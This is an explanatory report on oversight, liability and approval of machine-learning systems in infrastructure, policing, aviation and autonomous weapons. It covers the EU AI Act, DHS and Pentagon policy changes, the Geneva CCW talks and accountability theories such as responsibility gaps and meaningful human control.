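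Grid operators must keep electricity supply and demand in balance from second to second, so errors can spread quickly. On 14 August 2003, alarm software in an Ohio control room failed, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that they had lost their alarms. Meanwhile, power lines sagged into trees and switched off. The failure spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. The software was conventionally programmed, but a monitor based on machine learning can also fail without operators noticing.

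A flaw shared by many devices can be especially disruptive on an electricity grid. If one model switched on 500,000 home car chargers of 7 kW each at once, demand would jump by 3.5 gigawatts, nearly twice the largest sudden loss of generation that the British grid normally plans for. British rules require chargers to add a random delay, which spreads out the jump regardless of why the model switched them on. The delay is an inexpensive programmed limit on a learned component.

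Water moves slowly, and storage tanks give operators hours to respond, but a treatment error can reach everyone a treatment plant supplies. In May 2000, contaminated water in Walkerton, Ontario, killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill. Staff had neglected chlorine checks and falsified records. The public inquiry found that continuous monitors, which could have sounded an alarm and shut off the well, would have prevented the outbreak. This is a strong case for automation but not for machine learning, because a chlorine limit is easy to program.

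The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components here are systems that protect the infrastructure or people, such as those that monitor water pressure. A solar forecasting system probably falls outside the definition, although a bad forecast can contribute to a blackout.

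The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and cybersecurity. Makers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance, whereas aircraft need approval from an outside inspector. The operator must monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the maker must report this within two days of learning of it.

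These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, as The National Law Review reported that month.

The Act also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, including those for policing and borders, but it exempts those for infrastructure.

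### The Homeland Security directive

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs border control, immigration enforcement and airport screening. Law enforcement was its most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), and its immigration and border agencies use face recognition extensively. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counts more than 200 uses of AI across the department.

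In autumn 2026 DHS revised its main AI policy, Directive 139-08. MeriTalk reported that the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in it, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer must consult the relevant officials and document the reasons, and cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy. The January 2025 version prohibited improper profiling and, in CDO Magazine's wording, "unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring". Because a waiver cannot override the law, it matters most for monitoring that is legal but that the department had judged improper.

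The revision also changed when a person must oversee the AI. The earlier version required oversight for any AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new one requires it for "high-impact" uses, in which the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. Officials could argue that the rule did not apply because a risk score was only one of several things they considered. The narrower rule lets the department concentrate its reviewers on the most important uses, but it also makes the classification harder for outsiders to check.

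The department kept its ban on relying solely on AI for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or refusals of benefits. It now specifies that support work such as translation does not count as sole reliance. But if a model mistranslates a traveller's answer, the officer making the decision may rely on false information.

### A false arrest in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, over the theft of watches from a shop in 2018. Face-recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. Police had then shown a set of photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft, and she picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case.

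Two people's identifications of Williams appeared to confirm the software's match, but all three were based on the same video. The contractor's choice added almost no evidence against him, because the software had already selected a man who resembled the thief.

False matches add up in any search for a few people among many. Software that wrongly matches one face in a million would return about 50 false matches from 50 million photographs, and if the collection has no photograph of the person sought, every match is false.

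A ban on sole reliance, like the one DHS kept, might not have helped Williams, since police could also point to the contractor's identification. Detroit's 2024 settlement with him went further, barring police from arresting someone on a face-recognition result alone or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. That rule requires evidence from another source, which was also needed during earlier false alarms in missile warning.

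The National Academies committee suggests that teams should undergo review before deploying machine learning in safety-critical systems, as researchers do before studying human subjects. The committee was concerned with physical safety, but a review board could also have asked Detroit's police what would count as independent evidence.

### Enemies, safe states, regulators and accident reports

The table compares these fields with transport and defence. Individual systems and countries differ.

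| Field | Enemy | Safe state | Outside regulator | Public accident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation and rail | Occasional interference | Most trains can stop; aircraft must land first | Approves systems before service | Normal |
| Nuclear power | Possible sabotage or attack | Shutdown, with continued cooling | Usually approves safety systems before use | Normal, without security details |
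| Grids and water | Hackers, and armies in wartime | Disconnection protects equipment but cuts off users | Usually sets rules for operators | Usual after large failures |
| Policing and borders | People avoiding identification | Often, to hold off and investigate | Mostly courts, after the event | Rare |
| Defence | Organised and well funded | Depends on the function | Mostly internal review | Selective, often secret |

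Like aviation, nuclear power has outside regulators and published accident reports, and its designers plan mainly for faults and accidents. But a nuclear plant can also face an enemy, as in Ukraine, where Russian forces have occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant since 2022. Shutting down a reactor also doesn't guarantee safety. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami disabled their cooling and three cores melted.

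Outside regulation is also less complete than the table suggests. In the United States, the Departments of Energy and Defense now run safety reviews for some new reactors. *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff may observe, ask questions and submit comments. An opinion piece in Fierce Network argues that proposals to cut the NRC's budget by about 8% and remove nearly 200 posts would leave it less able to refuse. Its author infers that this is the purpose of the cuts, but the budget figures alone do not prove it.

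For police, waiting is often close to a safe state, because officers can look for more evidence before they arrest anyone. But who benefits from a cautious default depends on where the system is used. Adelard suggests tuning face recognition at a site entrance to refuse entry when a match is uncertain. At a power station this delays a worker by a few minutes, but at a border the same setting could turn away someone fleeing danger.

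Policing is closest to defence in its secrecy. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that American police often did not tell defendants that face recognition had led to their arrest. Police and border systems will also go into a non-public part of the EU's register of high-risk AI. DHS publishes an inventory of its uses, which is more than most armed forces do, but nobody can learn from a list of uses how often they go wrong. Unlike a person killed in a mistaken air strike, Williams was able to learn about the match and sue, which is how his case became public.

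## Who answers for the harm

When a learned component contributes to a wrongful death, the victim cannot sue as Robert Williams did, so others must ask who should explain what happened, who should pay, and who deserves blame. A government can explain and pay even if none of its staff did anything wrong. Blame is harder to place, because people usually deserve it only for what they could have foreseen and controlled. A responsibility gap is said to exist when a machine does wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible.

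### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that makers and operators normally answer for a machine because they can predict what it will do, and that they can no longer predict this if the machine changes its behaviour by learning. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

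Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. A pilot who did that could stand trial for a war crime. Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. A war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmer could not foresee what the machine would do.
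3. The commander could not control which targets it chose.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and using such weapons is wrong.

The first step is too strong if it means someone must be to blame for every death. A gun crew may check an ammunition depot carefully, fire at it lawfully, and kill a shepherd nobody could have known was there. A weaker version holds that someone must be answerable when a machine does what would be a crime if a person did it, which covers Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject even this emphasis on responsibility. They think the main question is whether a weapon distributes risks fairly, which regulators could ensure by controlling how companies design and make it.

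The second step confuses foreseeing a particular error with foreseeing that errors of that kind may occur. Suppose a team trains a vehicle recogniser on images that include no ambulances, knowing that an army will use it in a city. The team cannot say which ambulance the model will misread, but it can foresee that the model may misread some. Sparrow accepts that if the team warns the army, much of the responsibility passes to whoever fields the model. The step is stronger when the army keeps the place of use secret from the developers. Monkhouse, a safety engineer at the vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA, asks in *Automotive and defence can learn from each other* how to protect engineers who must release a product that nobody can fully analyse or test.

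Few people dispute the fourth step, although the law punishes companies, which cannot suffer either. A fine on a company affects its owners and managers, who can change how it behaves. A model has no money or reputation to lose, and retraining it is a repair rather than a punishment.

### A weapon that errs once in a hundred times

The third step can be tested on a commander who knows that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in every hundred attacks. He cannot tell which attack will go wrong. But if he orders 300 attacks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is

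1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Whoever decides to deploy a machine learning system has little control over any single error but full control over whether to accept the risk of errors, and so is responsible for that choice. Armies already assign responsibility this way for artillery, because some shells miss their targets.

Whether the commander is to blame depends on his reasons for accepting the risk and on his alternatives. Accepting it may be justified if the drones are hunting missile launchers in open country. It is reckless if they are hunting lone trucks near a market, or if an officer could have checked each target in time. If the true error rate was one in ten and the testers missed this because they left out cities, they may be more to blame than the commander, unless he knew about the omission.

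A gap in responsibility remains when the developers and testers worked carefully, the commander had good reasons to use the weapon, and it then did something terrible that no test had suggested. This gap is narrower than the one Sparrow describes, but still a serious possibility for learned components.

A more common difficulty is that many people each contribute a little to the harm. One person may have mislabelled some images, another shortened the tests and a third skipped a check, and none of them did enough to seem responsible for a death. The Minab strike has led to such a dispute.

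### Commanders, states and human subordinates

Military law has a doctrine of command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot do so because it has no criminal intent.

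Prosecutors could instead charge the commander for his own decision to use the weapon. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness is often not enough. But in 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could suffice for the crime of attacking civilians, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. Countries can also make it a crime under their own military law to field such weapons recklessly, which would close part of the gap without a treaty.

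Under the laws of war, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is found guilty, and may owe compensation for violations. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. Such payments help the families, but they come from taxpayers and may give individual officers little reason to be more careful.

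Another reply is that the gap in responsibility is no wider than with human subordinates. A commander cannot foresee or control everything a soldier does, and when a soldier makes an honest mistake, often nobody is punished. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the crew mistook an aid worker for a bomber. That December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

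The comparison works for honest mistakes but not for Sparrow's case. A soldier who kills prisoners on purpose is himself to blame, and fear of a trial may stop him. Investigators can also ask a soldier what he saw and why he fired. The Kabul case mostly shows that armed forces may decline to punish people even when no machine makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

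The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blame for an accident with an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

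Her main examples are Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France crash. Public accounts of both stressed human error, although misleading indicators and warnings had made it hard for the operators to understand what was wrong.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and its failure to guard against their inattention. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Although she was at fault, the case shows how unevenly the penalties can fall.

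A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can occur together. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, an institution may blame whoever signed the approval. An officer who approves hundreds of targets per shift on a screen is badly placed to refuse them but easy to identify afterwards. Elish chose her cases to illustrate this pattern, so they do not show how common it is.

### How aviation and rail divide liability

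Aviation and rail partly avoid the problem by separating compensation from blame. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline pay for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, whether or not it was at fault, up to a limit that is now about $200,000. Above that amount, the airline can escape liability by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The bereaved can claim without first working out which component failed, and an airline that pays can try to recover the money from the aircraft's maker.

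European rail law makes the railway company liable for passengers' deaths and injuries, with exceptions such as when it could not have avoided the cause despite taking due care. Accident investigators in aviation and rail look for causes, while courts deal with fault separately. European law protects aviation staff who report honest mistakes, but not those who were grossly negligent.

| Who | Aviation and rail | Defence, mainly in the United States |
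|---|---|---|
| Operating organisation | Compensates passengers, often without proof of fault | May pay the bereaved, usually without admitting liability |
| Maker | Can be liable for defective products | Often protected if it met approved specifications and disclosed known dangers |
| Staff | Can face prosecution for serious negligence | Face discipline or trial, mostly by their own forces |

Relatives of people killed when a US Navy ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had supplied the ship's weapon system. In 1992 an appeals court rejected their claims because American law bars suits over combat activities. One reason for that rule is that fear of lawsuits could make commanders hesitate in battle, but the rule also leaves weapon makers with less financial reason to prevent errors.

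In civil transport cases, courts have sometimes looked beyond the operator most directly involved and held companies or managers responsible. After a speeding tram overturned in Croydon, south London, in 2016, killing seven people, a jury acquitted the driver, but a judge fined Transport for London and the tram operator a total of £14 million for failing to deal with known risks. After the Überlingen collision, a man who had lost his family in it killed the controller. A Swiss court later convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, mostly managers.

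The 737 MAX case shows that large payments do not settle who was to blame. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Learned components make it harder for a claimant to prove a defect, because even the maker may not know why a model erred. A new European product liability law covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Under this law, courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. No army offers civilians in a war zone a comparable way to claim for harm.

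### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, but did not give it a precise philosophical definition. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
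- **Tracing.** At least one person in its design or use understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects, and its actions can be traced back to that person.

A landmine fails the tracking condition because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The engineer who laid it may understand it perfectly, so its effects can still be traced to someone. A radar recogniser that has learned to identify a vehicle by the ground behind it also fails to track the right facts, even when its answer is correct.

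A person can approve an action when neither condition is met. An officer who accepts a name in 20 seconds, without knowing how the model works or what evidence it used, does not understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition. The officer's approval also does not make the model respond to the right facts. A ship's automatic gun could arguably meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot, if it reliably distinguished missiles from aircraft and a captain who understood its limits had chosen when to switch it on.

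That result will trouble anyone who believes a person should decide on each killing. The conditions can also be met to varying degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not set a minimum for either. An army would still need tests like those used to estimate error rates and catch rates.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has argued that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that direct manual control can sometimes make an attack less accurate. Both points are reasonable, but the directive's phrase concerns what people are able to do, not whether the machine responds to the right facts, and it lets the department decide what is appropriate.

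### The elements agreed in Geneva

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

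The elements are not binding. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised them the following week, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They describe autonomous weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply, and call for control and human judgement to ensure compliance. They also call for states to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and ensure that people can understand its use and expected effects. A final part covers responsibility and accountability.

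The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day of the talks that the test is what a weapon can do, whatever its makers designed it for. A weapon still fits the description if its users choose a class of targets, such as tanks, and it picks the individual tanks itself. Sending it against a particular formation that the users have identified is different. The distinction resembles the American one between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

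A draft discussed in March stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed this statement and added that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Drafts had used a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026) reported in January, in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, that some observers wanted to strengthen that phrase.

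States removed much of what would make such control easier to check. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. The group blames Russia and the United States, among others. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* cites a Washington Post report that the two countries also got negotiators to drop a requirement for a person to verify targets selected by AI.

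These deletions matter for the responsibility gap. A commander who does not know how reliable a weapon is cannot properly judge the risk of using it, and without traceable records investigators may not be able to determine who made the decisive mistake. A statement in the elements that people remain responsible does not help a court identify those people.

Some deletions had a legal explanation. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the deadline, In den Bosch removed one paragraph because its "shall" sounded like treaty language to some states, while "should" might have weakened their existing duties. Turkey accepted the final text only on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

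### The case for binding rules, and the case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but wanted to add two rules. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. That ban would cover Sparrow's example. The second rule would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles, so a ship's gun could still shoot down missiles automatically. Other objects can change use within a day, as when a bus that carries troops in the morning carries schoolchildren in the afternoon.

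Supporters also argue that common rules would keep countries from interpreting the law differently. Austria told the preparatory meeting that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the outstanding issues. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but could accept one that combined binding and non-binding parts.

Russia replied that existing law already applies in full and that states should choose their own methods of control. Like Arkin, it also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, an argument that depends on the same unproven ability to recognise civilians. India warned against impeding legitimate research or stigmatising new technology. The United States said that experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review weapons they have modified.

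Existing law prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so they are illegal even without a treaty. But it does not specify how reliable a learned recogniser must be, how to test it or what records an army must keep. Airlines also have a general duty of care, yet regulators still set detailed requirements for aircraft. The best argument for waiting to set such requirements for weapons is that states do not yet agree on what they should be.

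### The November review conference

By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate, including 66 parties to the convention, just over half of its membership, according to Stop Killer Robots. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations.

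The review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without that commitment. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night. A "protocol", which would have been a binding addition to the convention, became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. a weaker text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news reports agree on the outcome.

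Russia was one of several obstacles. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

The experts will now work on an instrument and report back in 2028. The instrument could still become binding, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The consensus rule may matter more than the mandate's wording, because even a mandate to "negotiate" would have left Russia or the United States free to reject the finished treaty.

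Supporters of new rules could negotiate them outside the current talks, as other governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa and India oppose this because parallel rules could divide states further. A separate treaty could set stricter limits without every military power's agreement, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and five European countries near Russia, including Finland and Poland, have recently left it.

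## Who can refuse approval

Until states agree on common rules for autonomous weapons, each government checks its own. Civil aviation and rail depend on independent approval, in which someone outside the project sees the evidence and can refuse it. That person needs the full evidence, because a summary isn't enough to judge a system, and the power to refuse approval, because advice alone may not stop a bad decision.

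### Certification and accident investigation

A company that wants to sell a new airliner must get a type certificate from a regulator, such as EASA in Europe or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The company and the regulator first agree on which rules apply and what evidence will show that the design meets them. If a feature is so new that no rule covers it, the regulator writes special conditions. The company then submits analyses and test results, and the regulator's engineers can attend tests and ask for more. Without the certificate, airlines cannot carry passengers in the aircraft. Later design changes also need approval.

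In Britain, the Office of Rail and Road must likewise authorise a new type of train before it enters service. Independent assessors examine the risk assessment and check the train against technical standards.

A different body investigates accidents. Under international aviation rules, an investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. That makes it easier for pilots and engineers to describe their own mistakes. Other countries with a stake in the accident, such as the one where the aircraft was designed, can take part, and the investigators publish a final report. Britain set up its Rail Accident Investigation Branch in 2005 on similar principles, after an inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove collision, which killed 31 people.

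Investigators can usually only recommend changes, while the regulator can order them. An airworthiness directive requires every operator of an aircraft type to make a repair or follow a procedure, so one accident can lead to a fix for the whole fleet. Because investigators do not approve designs themselves, they can criticise the regulator that approved a design.

### What Boeing approved for itself

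The FAA certified the 737 MAX, but the aircraft's software caused two crashes. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees carry out some checks on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do them all. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing.

The arrangement was weak on every part of the definition of independence. Boeing employed the people who checked its design, and in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and an international panel found in 2019 that FAA staff had received only fragmentary information about the system.

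The FAA had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX but hesitated to use it. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed three months later. China grounded the aircraft one day after that crash, European regulators after two days, and the FAA after three, on 13 March.

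Delegation may still be sensible for routine work, such as checking a seat design much like an approved one. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than the FAA did. In 2020 Congress limited delegation for new safety-critical features and made it illegal to pressure employees who act for the FAA. Having several regulators was also valuable, because other countries could ground the aircraft without waiting for the FAA, which had approved it. A weapon normally has no second regulator that could do this.

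### How a weapon gets approval

A new weapon may go through a legal review, a policy review and operational tests. Each addresses a different question, and people inside the same ministry usually carry it out.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member countries to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether users can aim it at a specific military target. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974.

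The reviewers can answer these questions about a rifle without knowing where soldiers will use it. For a learned target recogniser, the answer to the last question depends on its error rate in the place of use, so the lawyers need test results that may not exist. They must also decide how much retraining makes it a new weapon. Article 36 does not set an error rate or require governments to publish their reviews, and most governments don't publish them. Only a minority of members are known to have a regular review procedure.

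**Senior review.** US Directive 3000.09 adds two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The reviewers look for a completed legal review, ways to limit unintended engagements and evidence of realistic testing.

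Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval, nor do some operator-supervised ones, such as ships' guns that defend against sudden missile attacks. The rule for modified weapons is better suited to machine learning. According to the directive's text in AGORA's database entry, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. In principle, that covers a recognition system approved for the desert and then moved to a city, but someone has to notice the difference and judge it substantial.

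When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, it created a working group to support the senior officials. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiments, told Breaking Defense that the senior officials were still "ultimately making the call". These officials all serve the same Secretary of Defense. The Deputy Secretary can waive their review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need.

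Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own equipment. The director approves or rejects test plans for major weapons and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. By law, a major programme cannot go into full production until soldiers have tested the weapon in realistic conditions and the director has reported the results. However, the director cannot stop the Pentagon from buying a weapon that did badly in the tests. Many small drones and software tools fall outside the office's oversight.

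Britain's Military Aviation Authority can withhold certification and stop unsafe activities. Britain set it up in 2010 as a result of Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod explosion. It is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also regulates other military activities, including those on land and at sea, and is separate from the commands that buy and operate equipment. A named senior officer remains personally accountable for the risk to life. The rules also allow emergency clearances based on limited evidence.

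The Defence Safety Authority comes closest to a civil regulator, though it still works for the Ministry of Defence. It also deals mainly with danger to service personnel and the public, not with whether a target recogniser picks the right target.

| Check | Who can refuse | Who can waive or override it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner certification | A civil regulator | The regulator, by granting an exemption | Rules, certificates, most exemptions and mandatory fixes |
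| Article 36 review | The government's own reviewers, or the officials they advise | Nobody under the treaty, but no outsider checks compliance | Usually nothing |
| Directive 3000.09 | Any of the three senior officials | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need | The procedure, but not decisions on particular weapons |
| US operational testing | The director, for test plans only | Pentagon leaders can buy despite a bad report | An annual report, with some findings withheld |
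| British military aviation | The Military Aviation Authority | The Authority, by granting a waiver | Rules and many accident inquiries, with some details removed |

The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) about its reviews of particular autonomous weapons, but AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes a provision on notifying Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. Lawmakers can then ask why, but they may learn of a waiver only after the weapon is in use, and they may not be able to discuss it publicly.

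### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so no authority can use it to refuse them approval. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not on who makes it. If a company sells an image recogniser to an army, the Act does not apply to that use. If border police later use the same recogniser, the company and the police may both have duties under the Act.

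The EU's AI Act exempts military AI because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. EU lawmakers also considered the laws of war a more suitable framework for military AI. But those laws do not require the technical records and incident reports that the Act requires for high-risk civil systems. The exemption does not prevent a member state from adopting similar rules for its own forces. The regulation that established EASA's powers also excludes military aircraft.

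### American changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal powers, but with half the staff it must examine fewer test plans or spend less time on each, just as learned components are making tests harder to design.

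Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, and it treated slowness as the greater danger. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the risks to national security of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alignment here means how well a system does what its users intend. The comparison is plausible for a language model that drafts travel plans, but imperfect alignment in a weapon can mean attacking the wrong people. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk.

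President Trump's June memorandum ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed, but the memorandum also ordered officials to test AI systems rigorously, produce standard testing methods within 120 days and review the directive every year. The memorandum defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which does not require people to approve any action beforehand.

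By early December the Pentagon had not published the updated directive, so outsiders could examine only the 2023 text. The Pentagon may have missed the September deadline or issued the update without making it public.

A House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The change could bring target-ranking software under the directive for the first time.

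On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone defences into use faster. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. They should complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within about ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If testing shows that the risk is low or manageable, officials can grant temporary or conditional approval.

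The memo makes refusing harder than approving. According to ExecutiveGov, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy that requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The published accounts mention no requirement to record a "risk of action" for approvals.

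According to the department's release, reposted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo does not change the rules on when forces may use these defences or authorise any compromise of public safety. The memo also covers jammers and sensors that involve no machine learning. A ten-day review can be thorough if the evidence is complete when the ten days begin, so the protection depends on whether a reviewer can safely tell a hurried commander that the evidence is incomplete.

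Two days after signing that memo, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply drones and robots to the whole US military. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that another memo, dated 30 November, gave the project's leaders until 4 December to send guidance to the forces, until 31 December to consult Congress on the command's powers and until 7 January 2027 to put forward a commander. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

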